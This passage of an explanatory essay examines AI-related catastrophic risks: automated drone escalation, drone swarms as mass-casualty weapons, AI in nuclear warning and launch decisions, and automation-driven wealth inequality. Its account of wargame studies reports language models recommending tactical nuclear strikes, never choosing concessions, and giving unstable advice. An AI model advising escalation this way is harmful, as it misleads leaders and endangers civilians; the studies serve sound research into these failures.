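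In other respects, a war is easier to stop than a market crash. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second, but a drone has to fly to its target and often destroys itself when it gets there. At 150 kilometres an hour, it takes 40 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, which leaves time for the two governments to talk by phone. Missiles are far faster, and forces that face each other across a border might have only seconds. But every exchange of fire uses up ammunition. Once a side has fired everything within reach, it can't continue until more arrives, and a commander can decide not to send it.

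A flash war is therefore most plausible as the first hour of a war between forces that are already close together. Leaders would then have to respond to destroyed bases and dead soldiers without knowing who fired first or whether the other side meant to. This could be extremely dangerous, especially if they have nuclear weapons, but people would be making the decisions again. The first hour would lead to a global catastrophe only if leaders kept choosing to fight or had already given up the ability to stop.

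### The border drones

In Critch and Tsimerman's story of a drone war, leaders have largely given up that ability. Robots and cheap solar power make countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose from a conflict. Governments promote fighting between drones as cheaper and more humane than fighting between soldiers. Eventually, AI systems control fleets of tens of millions of drones, and crossing one of the red lines in their software sets off the chain of automatic attacks.

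Each step depends on an assumption that could turn out to be false.

| Step in the story | What it assumes | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Countries trade less and prepare for war | Automation makes them self-sufficient, and this makes them more hostile | Advanced chips and many minerals still come from a few countries |
| AI controls nearly all drones | Commanders accept automatic attacks by whole fleets as well as single drones | Governments usually guard the power to start a war |
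| Leaders put red lines into software | They prefer an automatic response to keeping a choice | A leader can threaten retaliation without automating it |
| Each counterattack crosses a more serious line | Responses are larger than the attacks that provoke them | Programmers could make the responses equal or smaller |
| Leaders can't stop the fighting | They have no working stop command, or fear that using it will look weak | Losing a war also makes leaders unpopular |
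| The conflict becomes global | Many countries have similar systems and get drawn in | Distant countries can stay out |
| Drones keep fighting as people die | Machines also handle supply, repair and power | Most of this work still needs people |
| Almost everyone dies | Weapons made to fight drones also kill civilians everywhere | Nothing in the story gives them a reason to |

Whether the fighting grows or fades depends on the size of the counterattacks. Suppose the first violation involves 10 drones and each response is k times as large as the attack before it. The nth response then involves 10 × kⁿ drones. If k is 1.5, the 29th response involves more than a million drones. If k is 0.8, the attacks shrink, and the entire conflict uses about 50 drones. Critch and Tsimerman call the counterattacks "overly zealous", which in effect assumes that k is above 1.

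Leaders might well choose such a setting because a threat to hit back harder is more frightening than one to hit back equally, and it has no downside as long as nobody crosses the line. But the threat deters only if the enemy knows about it, and an enemy who knows where the lines are can avoid them. The greatest danger comes from lines that leaders keep secret or change too often for the other side to follow, which could easily happen during tense negotiations.

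The speed of the responses also matters. At one response a minute, 29 responses take about half an hour. If drones need 40 minutes to reach their targets each time, the same escalation takes more than 19 hours, which gives leaders time to call each other or shut the system down.

The final row has the least support. Drone fleets fighting at a border could destroy armies, ports and power stations, and hunger might then kill far more people than the drones. But to kill almost everyone, the war would have to reach countries that had no part in it. The scenario's early steps deserve attention even though the ending doesn't follow from them.

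### Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Someone could use drones for mass killing deliberately, without any accident or escalation. Stuart Russell, among others, has argued that small armed drones could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could launch as many of them as he could afford. By contrast, a thousand rifles need a thousand soldiers. Governments normally reserve the term "weapons of mass destruction" for nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so the claim is that drone swarms could kill on a similar scale.

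A simple calculation supports Russell's claim for a single city. Suppose each drone weighs a kilogram, costs $500 and carries enough explosive to kill one person. A swarm of 100,000 would cost $50 million, less than many fighter jets, and a few large lorries could carry it. If half the drones succeeded, they would kill 50,000 people. Even if jamming, walls and closed windows stopped nine in ten, the rest would kill 10,000, more than three times as many as died in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

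To cause extinction by killing all 8 billion people at the same 50 per cent success rate, an attacker would need 16 billion drones. Ukraine's wartime industry makes millions of drones a year, but even a country that made 10 million a year would need 1,600 years to build that many. They would cost $8 trillion, roughly three years of world military spending. A fully automated industry could reduce the time and the cost, so neither makes the attack physically impossible, but it would be very hard to prepare in secret.

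Range is a bigger obstacle. A small drone that can attack anything within 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres, so reaching all the land outside Antarctica would take some 430,000 launch sites, and more in practice because the circles would have to overlap to avoid gaps. The attacker could skip the emptiest half of the land, but survivors would be most likely to hide there. Larger drones fly further but cost more. In June 2025, Ukraine got around the range limit for a few targets by taking small drones deep into Russia by lorry and launching them at airfields. An attacker trying to reach everyone would have to do this on every inhabited island and in every mountain valley, while armies and police tried to stop the attack.

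Killing the last people would also be much harder than killing the first. If each wave of drones killed 90 per cent of those still alive, four waves would reduce a population of 8 billion to 800,000, and killing everyone would take ten. After the first wave, the survivors would know what to hide from, and the people who were easiest to find would already be dead. The factories and supply lines would have to keep running throughout, even though their workers would be among the targets.

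Conventional autonomous weapons alone could kill enormous numbers of people, but they could hardly cause extinction unless machines also ran the mines, factories and power stations that supply them and kept hunting survivors for years. They could more plausibly contribute to extinction by starting a war in which countries use nuclear or biological weapons.

Small groups could also misuse cheap drones, but they are even less likely to achieve anything on this scale. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) wrote that AI did not yet seem to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society. They were considering AI-assisted threats in general, and warned that their conclusion might reflect only the technology of the time.

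### How far delegation has gone

Most autonomous weapons in use are far more limited than the ones in these scenarios. According to the ICRC, armies typically use them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. Many stay fixed in one place, and apart from landmines, almost all have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. The ICRC is worried because armies are relaxing the limits on where and against what they use these weapons, and are developing swarms.

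Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s. More recent cases are harder to classify, partly because outsiders rarely know what an operator did. A UN report in 2021 described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that pursued retreating forces in Libya, apparently without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputed this.

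The war in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards more autonomous weapons. In February 2025, Russia began using the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without contact with an operator. In Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields that June, operators still selected the final targets, but the drones could continue if they lost the signal. Grey and Segerie quote a Ukrainian commander who said that his side already carried out "fully robotic operations", although machines don't necessarily choose the targets in such operations.

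Just Security found neither reports that the United States had authorised a fully autonomous offensive weapon nor a direct statement from the Pentagon that it hadn't. American policy is under review. In 2026, the White House told the Pentagon to speed up its use of AI and to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

The United States also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and to nominate a commander by 7 January. Such a command needs approval from Congress, but officials wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act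 in time.

Despite the name, the command's official mission is mainly to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. A person can still control an unmanned weapon by radio, so the plan is better evidence that fleets are growing than that human operators are being removed. But a larger fleet makes it harder to keep a person in control of every strike.

### Whether autonomy could save lives

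Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Frightened, angry or exhausted people make mistakes and sometimes commit war crimes. A machine has none of these feelings and applies the same rules every time. A robot can also wait longer before firing because it risks only itself, while a soldier who hesitates at a checkpoint may die. Grey and Segerie add that faster weapons might shorten wars, and point out that armies already trust air defence systems with life-and-death decisions. If autonomous weapons did kill fewer civilians, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

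The main reply is that the laws of war depend on context, which is hard to code. It is illegal to attack a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, although his shape and body heat may barely have changed. The ICRC argues that a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, wherever it goes and for as long as it stays active. That judgement is manageable for a gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea, but much harder for a drone that looks for fighters in a city. The supporters may therefore be right about only some weapons, and a machine that makes fewer errors in one setting could make more in another.

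Precision also has little to do with escalation, since an accurate strike that crosses an adversary's red line could still start a war. If autonomous weapons halved the number of civilians killed in each war but made wars three times as common, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to start drafting rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it legally binding.

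The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few can block what most want. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

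The talks are mostly about protecting people from unlawful attacks, but some of the proposed rules would also make a flash war less likely. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users can't predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on how long they operate, how large an area they cover and what they may attack, and supervision by someone who can switch them off. A drone that shuts down after an hour, or can't leave a small area, has few opportunities to escalate a conflict.

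Any agreement would be hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable test exists for AI, so an inspector could count a country's drones and still not know whether their software would wait for a human decision once a war began.

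## AI in nuclear decisions and the stability of deterrence

A border war between drone fleets would be far more dangerous if either country had nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, partly because anyone who did could expect terrible retaliation. AI could weaken that restraint by making retaliation less certain, or by giving leaders bad information and advice in a crisis.

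### Second-strike capability

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making it likely to lose more than it would gain. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Countries protect this ability by hiding some of their weapons on submarines or road-mobile launchers. The podcast *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* notes that the United States is 15 times as wealthy as Russia but can't simply impose its will, because Russia can credibly threaten a nuclear response.

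To escape retaliation, an attacker has to destroy almost all of its opponent's nuclear weapons. Suppose a country has 200 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average two survive, and the attacker has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying all 200. An even chance would require a success rate of about 99.65 per cent per launcher. This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. But a breakthrough that revealed every hiding place at once would give the attacker much better odds, and some analysts fear that AI could provide one.

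Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to launch nuclear weapons. A country that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has a reason to use them early, which gives its rival a reason to strike even earlier.

### Finding hidden weapons

AI might locate submarines by combining faint signals from a huge number of sensors, and recognise mobile launchers in satellite images. An attacker could then strike them first and try to shoot down the few missiles that survived.

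James Fearon gives the fullest reply in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that mutual vulnerability is "extremely hard to reliably escape", even with AGI. A country that lost confidence in its missiles could smuggle nuclear weapons into an enemy's cities in advance, and it wouldn't need AGI for that. An invader with swarms of AI-controlled drones would still risk losing some of its own cities. Fearon also objects to assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, people can imagine endless threats and no defence against them, so they can't sensibly compare policies.

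*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90%. The leading country could then afford the equipment for a disarming strike, while countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time.

Fearon's argument seems stronger unless one country gains a very large industrial lead, because the defender needs only a few weapons to get through. But his remedies are dangerous. Bombs hidden in foreign cities would be hard to guard, and their discovery could start a war. Fearon also accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence would be risky. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are already trying to upgrade their arsenals to fill what they see as gaps in deterrence.

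### Attacking a rival that is close to superintelligence

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) includes preventive war among five catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A country starts a preventive war to avoid facing a stronger enemy later. If it expects AGI to give its rival a decisive strategic advantage, it has an incentive to attack first. The incentive is strongest when the rival can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

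The attacker would have to expect something close to national ruin. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the US think tank IAPS, examines how China might respond if the United States were about to build superintelligence alone. Its first premise is that China would expect near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or the country would cease to be a great power.

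In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three ways such pressure could lead to war. They concluded that the probability was low in absolute terms, but that a country was more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also by a RAND researcher, raises practical objections to a proposal that the United States and China should deter each other by threatening to sabotage or attack AI projects. It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

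Poor intelligence looks like a strong reason for a country not to risk nuclear war over a rival's AI. Even with inside access to Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate the speed-up in the company's AI progress, and a foreign spy agency would probably do worse. But uncertainty doesn't always restrain leaders, who may assume the worst about a threat they can't measure. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a country might do so again if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

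### Command systems and false alarms

A country can also lose its deterrent if its leaders can't give orders. AI could help hackers break into the command systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues describe a country that enters a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win. Discovering an intruder could be just as dangerous, because the defender might not be able to tell spying from preparation for an attack.

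AI can help defenders too, by finding weaknesses before an enemy does. Countries can also retaliate without working communications. Each British nuclear-armed submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for use if an attack destroys the government. An attacker who cut every link to London could still face retaliation from the submarines.

A warning system can report an attack when there is none. The World Economic Forum (2018) describes the night of 26 September 1983, when a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on a screen. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm because the system reported only five American missiles, and he thought a real attack would involve far more.

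Petrov had reason to be suspicious because real nuclear attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and the chance of a surprise attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. The system would then raise about 36 false alarms for every real attack. AI could reduce the number of false alarms, but developers would have to train and test the system on simulations because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack between great powers.

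*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) finds that AI speeds up decisions and improves warning, but adds uncertainties that could lead to accidental nuclear escalation. Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, so if software identified it in one minute instead of the ten that analysts needed, leaders would have nine more minutes. They would lose that benefit if they felt they had to respond as quickly as the software. They have much less reason to hurry if their submarines would survive an attack, because they can wait to see whether any missiles land before retaliating.

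### Automated launch

The best-known precedent for automating a nuclear launch is Perimeter, or the "dead hand", a Soviet system from the 1980s. It was designed to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the Soviet leaders. Once switched on, the system monitored for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. By most accounts, if it detected both, it would have let a few officers in a bunker launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the remaining missiles.

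A system like this could make leaders more patient, since they would know that retaliation didn't depend on launching at the first warning. It could also make threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can strengthen a nuclear threat because it reduces human control. But reduced human control also makes a fault more dangerous, because no person can reconsider a fully automatic system's decision to launch.

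Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that countries are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways if they are confident in their second-strike capability. Rendall and colleagues likewise think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Better methods of finding submarines and launchers could therefore give frightened countries a reason to automate launch, making war more likely even if nobody used those methods to attack.

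A nuclear weapon can steer itself even if a person decides when to launch it. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour and avoid American defences by itself. It needs some autonomy because radio signals travel badly under water. After launching it, a person might struggle to call it back during a journey that could last days.

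### Pledges to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have made some commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. Israel and North Korea are not on its list.

| Country | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use | May 2026 |
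| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times | June 2022 |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | August 2022 |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a joint statement with the United States | November 2024 |
| Russia | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement | 2026 |
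| India | Human control of decisions about nuclear weapons | February 2026 |
| Pakistan | Support for a summit text with wording close to France's | 2024 |

China's commitment covers the final decision, while the American and French ones also cover the information that leads to it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. But governments haven't agreed what human control means, and the Arms Control Association found no active talks between the major nuclear powers on implementing or enforcing this principle.

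A leader could keep all of these promises and still do what a machine recommends. Operators under fire can develop a habit of trusting the machine, which researchers call automation bias, and leaders could do the same. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* quotes a media account of operators using Project Maven, an American system that identifies targets. They approved its conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The essay adds that outsiders can't tell whether the operators were careless or the system was better at the job.

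Automation bias would be worse in a nuclear crisis. A president might have ten minutes to decide how to respond when an AI system reports a 97 per cent chance that an attack is under way. If every adviser were relying on that system, nobody would have an independent reason to disagree, even though the president would still be "in the loop". Petrov was useful in 1983 because he had grounds for doubting the computer and enough authority to act on them. Horowitz thinks that automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI, but nuclear crises are so rare that leaders will get little practice.

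### Payne's simulated crises

If leaders are likely to listen to AI, its advice matters even when it controls no weapons. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely inspired by the early Cold War. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, though newer models have since surpassed all three. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

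On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, described only in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate the confusion of war, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and only the side that made the choice knew the change was an accident.

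At least one side used tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The models escalated to strategic threats, such as threatening to destroy major cities, in 76 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

No model ever chose any of the eight conciliatory options among the 30 available, which ranged from a symbolic concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

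Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look cautious. However, the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, including an expected nuclear attack and the overthrow of the government, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the stakes.

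The rules may explain much of the escalation. The software generally gave territory to whichever side had escalated further, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. In several scenarios, the models were told that backing down would lead to disaster. In one, they were told that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Making concessions under these rules would usually have been a bad strategy. Real leaders also fear looking weak, but they and their families live in the cities that the other side would destroy.

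### What such games can show

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) praise the care in Payne's study but argue that using games between AI systems as a guide to human crises is a "category error". Analysts run wargames to learn how people reason under pressure, which is why they question the players afterwards, whereas a game between language models provides evidence about the models.

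Panda and Reddie aren't surprised that the models escalated. The classic books on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. They express their doubts in private meetings, and records of those meetings rarely become training data.

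Although this explanation helps account for the results, a model that recommends escalation because its training text contained too many threats is still giving dangerous advice. In *Shall we play a game?*, his account of the study, Payne writes that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT", but that the findings matter because models are starting to support human strategists.

The games can therefore show how a model might fail as an adviser, such as by abandoning its restraint when a deadline approaches. They can't give the probability of a nuclear war, because Payne chose the scenarios, the scoring and the accident rate.

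### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark and the 2024 studies

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found much less readiness to use nuclear weapons. The team gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country each model was advising and the wording of the question, and asked each version five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Recommendations to threaten or use them ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

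The gap between 2 per cent and Payne's 95 per cent is smaller than it looks, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scoring and scenarios, the pressure of an opponent who fights back, and differences between the models.

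Jensen and colleagues also found that the advice was unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A model whose advice changes when the same question is repeated is a poor guide in a crisis. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. That difference isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear policies.

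Neither study compared the models with people. A 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues did, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne and to Jensen and colleagues, the models in that experiment could be more aggressive than national security experts, and their choices shifted with the details of the scenario. But the game had no nuclear options. The 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models played national leaders, did include nuclear weapons, and the models used them in rare cases, but it had no human players. These experiments give reasons to distrust AI advice, but they don't establish that a model would be more likely than a human leader to start a nuclear war.

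### From an AI error to a large nuclear exchange

For an AI error to cause a large nuclear war, all of the following would have to happen:

1. The error affects a decision about nuclear weapons, either through advice to leaders or through an automated system.
2. It makes an attack seem real, or makes escalation seem wise. Many errors would do neither.
3. Nobody corrects it in time. Other satellites, radars or advisers might contradict it, unless they depend on the same software.
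4. Leaders believe they can't afford to wait, most likely because they doubt that their weapons would survive a first strike.
5. They order a nuclear attack, and their officers obey.
6. The other side answers with nuclear weapons and doesn't accept that the attack was a mistake.
7. The exchange keeps growing until it involves hundreds or thousands of warheads. Leaders could still stop after the first few, as long as they can communicate and believe each other.

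A fully automatic launch system would remove the fourth and fifth steps on the side that made the error.

A crisis also makes several of the steps more likely at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that on a quiet day each step has a one in three chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened. The whole sequence then has a chance of about 1 in 2,200. If a crisis raised the chance of each of the third to sixth steps to 80 per cent, the chance of the whole sequence would be about 1 in 66. In this example, the same software error is more than 30 times as dangerous when both sides already expect an attack.

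## How automation could produce extreme inequality

The inequality scenario begins with ordinary business decisions to replace workers with cheaper machines. Companies have done this for more than two centuries, and wages have risen enormously over that time. Anyone who expects a different outcome from AI has to explain what would change.

### Why machines have needed people

Economists use "capital" to mean everything productive apart from people's work, from hammers to data centres. The labour share is the part of total income that people receive for working, and the rest goes to the owners of capital.

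So far, production has needed both capital and labour. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, illustrates this with hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to swing them. As owners accumulate hammers, they earn less from each one, while workers become scarcer relative to hammers and can charge more. Rich people who save a lot therefore lower the return on their own wealth and raise other people's wages.

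The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace workers. Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines. If companies respond by using 5 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5, and if they use 20 per cent more, it is about 2. Accumulating capital raises workers' share of income when the elasticity is below 1 and lowers it when the elasticity is above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

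Machines that could do all work would change this because they wouldn't need anyone to operate them. Owners could keep adding robots, including robots that build robots, without running short of workers.

### The labour share and the wage

Economists often describe production with a formula that holds the elasticity constant:

Y = [0.33 × K^ρ + 0.67 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The weight on capital is 0.33. If K and L both start at 1, labour receives 67 per cent of income.

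If capital grows 100-fold while the number of workers stays the same, and employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, the result depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and K^ρ is 10. The labour share falls from 67 per cent to 0.67/(3.3 + 0.67), or 17 per cent. But output grows almost 16-fold, so wages are about four times as high as before.

| Elasticity | Output | Labour share | Wage | Owners' total income |
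|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 99.5% | 2.2 times | Falls by 98% |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 67% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 17% | 4 times | 40 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 34 times | 2% | Unchanged | 100 times |

Extreme inequality therefore does not imply poverty. When the elasticity is 2, workers lose most of their share of the economy but are still four times as rich as before. Even in the last row, where machines can replace workers in everything, the wage stays the same. Anyone arguing that automation will make most people poor has to give another reason for wages to fall.

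### When wages would fall below subsistence

One such reason is a shortage of something that neither people nor machines can make more of, such as land. Suppose robots that can replace people perfectly expand the workforce 100-fold, and their owners build enough factories and tools to match. Wages wouldn't need to change if nothing else were scarce, but if land and minerals are scarce, every worker, human or robot, has less of them to work with.

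How far the wage falls depends on the share of world income that goes to the owners of these resources, which is now about 5 per cent. In a standard model that keeps the share fixed at that level, a 100-fold larger workforce lowers the wage by only about 20 per cent. If the share were 50 per cent, the wage would fall by 90 per cent. Trammell and Patel think the share may stay low for a long time, but would presumably approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world.

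Better technology could keep wages up for a time. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that this can't last forever, because even at 1 per cent productivity growth a year, output per worker would multiply by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe after 30,000 years. Once progress slowed, scarcity would push wages down. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence, the minimum needed to keep a worker alive, because people starved and the resulting shortage of workers pushed wages back up. Robots would prevent that shortage, and a robot might cost less to run than a person costs to feed. The essay puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100, but these are the author's guesses, not results from the model.

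In a separate post, Trammell describes another way wages could fall, even without a shortage of land. Owners can invest in tools that help people work or in machines that work alone. If the machines improve much faster than the tools, owners shift their money to the machines, leaving workers with fewer tools and lower wages. In Trammell's formula, if a third of the income from work done with tools goes to the tools' owners, making the stand-alone machines 100 times as productive would cut the tools available to each worker to a thousandth of their previous level, and the wage to a tenth. If tools improved as quickly as the machines, wages would rise.

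As some economists argue, people will always find work because they will always have a comparative advantage in something, but that work could pay very little. Comparative advantage means that two parties both gain from trading, even if one of them is better at everything. It doesn't guarantee the weaker party a minimum income.

Restrepo (2025) gives a more substantial reply in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that AGI can do all work but needs computing power for each task. A worker is then paid what it would cost to do the same work by computer. As computing power grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero. By the high estimate Restrepo cites, a brain performs 10^18 operations a second, and the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. All human brains together would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of total computing power.

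Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people do today, they would produce as much as they used to. If they were producing less than that in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. That cannot happen, because a competitive economy already arranges its workers to produce the most it can.

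The proof fails if the people in the zone need land or energy and have to outbid robot owners to get it. Restrepo thinks AGI would limit this problem by increasing the supply of such resources. His result is also about total wages, so wages could still drop suddenly for people whose skills are no longer scarce.

Even if wages fell below subsistence, people wouldn't necessarily starve. In *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs, expect wages to collapse while living standards rise, because people also have income from other sources, such as investments. That would do little for someone who has no investments, so it matters who owns the capital.

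### Trammell and Patel's argument

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital has lowered returns and raised wages. They think he will probably be right about the future, because under full automation accumulating capital would no longer have these effects. They don't predict when full automation will happen.

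The argument that automation could produce extreme inequality starts with who owns wealth today. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for company shares. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Much of the poorer half's wealth is in houses, which are not used to produce robots or computer chips.

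As nearly all income came to depend on capital, the distribution of income would grow to resemble the distribution of capital. Inequality would then continue to rise if some people kept saving more or earning better returns than others. Trammell and Patel expect rich investors to keep their advantage partly because many fast-growing companies don't sell shares to the public. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19 per cent.

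Small differences in growth rates matter more when growth is fast. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 8, the first will be about six times as large as the second after a century. If automation multiplied both rates by five, to 50 and 40 per cent, it would be about 1,000 times as large. Talented newcomers couldn't catch up by working or starting companies, because machines would do both better.

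The same would apply to countries. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by importing equipment for workers who had little of it, but they lose this opportunity when equipment no longer needs workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to those who saved the most among the people who were richest at the time of the transition, or their heirs.

They propose a steep tax on large fortunes. Governments would have to agree on it worldwide, because robot factories could move almost anywhere. They think democracies would find redistribution easier in one respect, since they would no longer need to reward people for working hard. Whether democracy would survive once workers lost their economic importance is a separate question.

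### Objections to the argument

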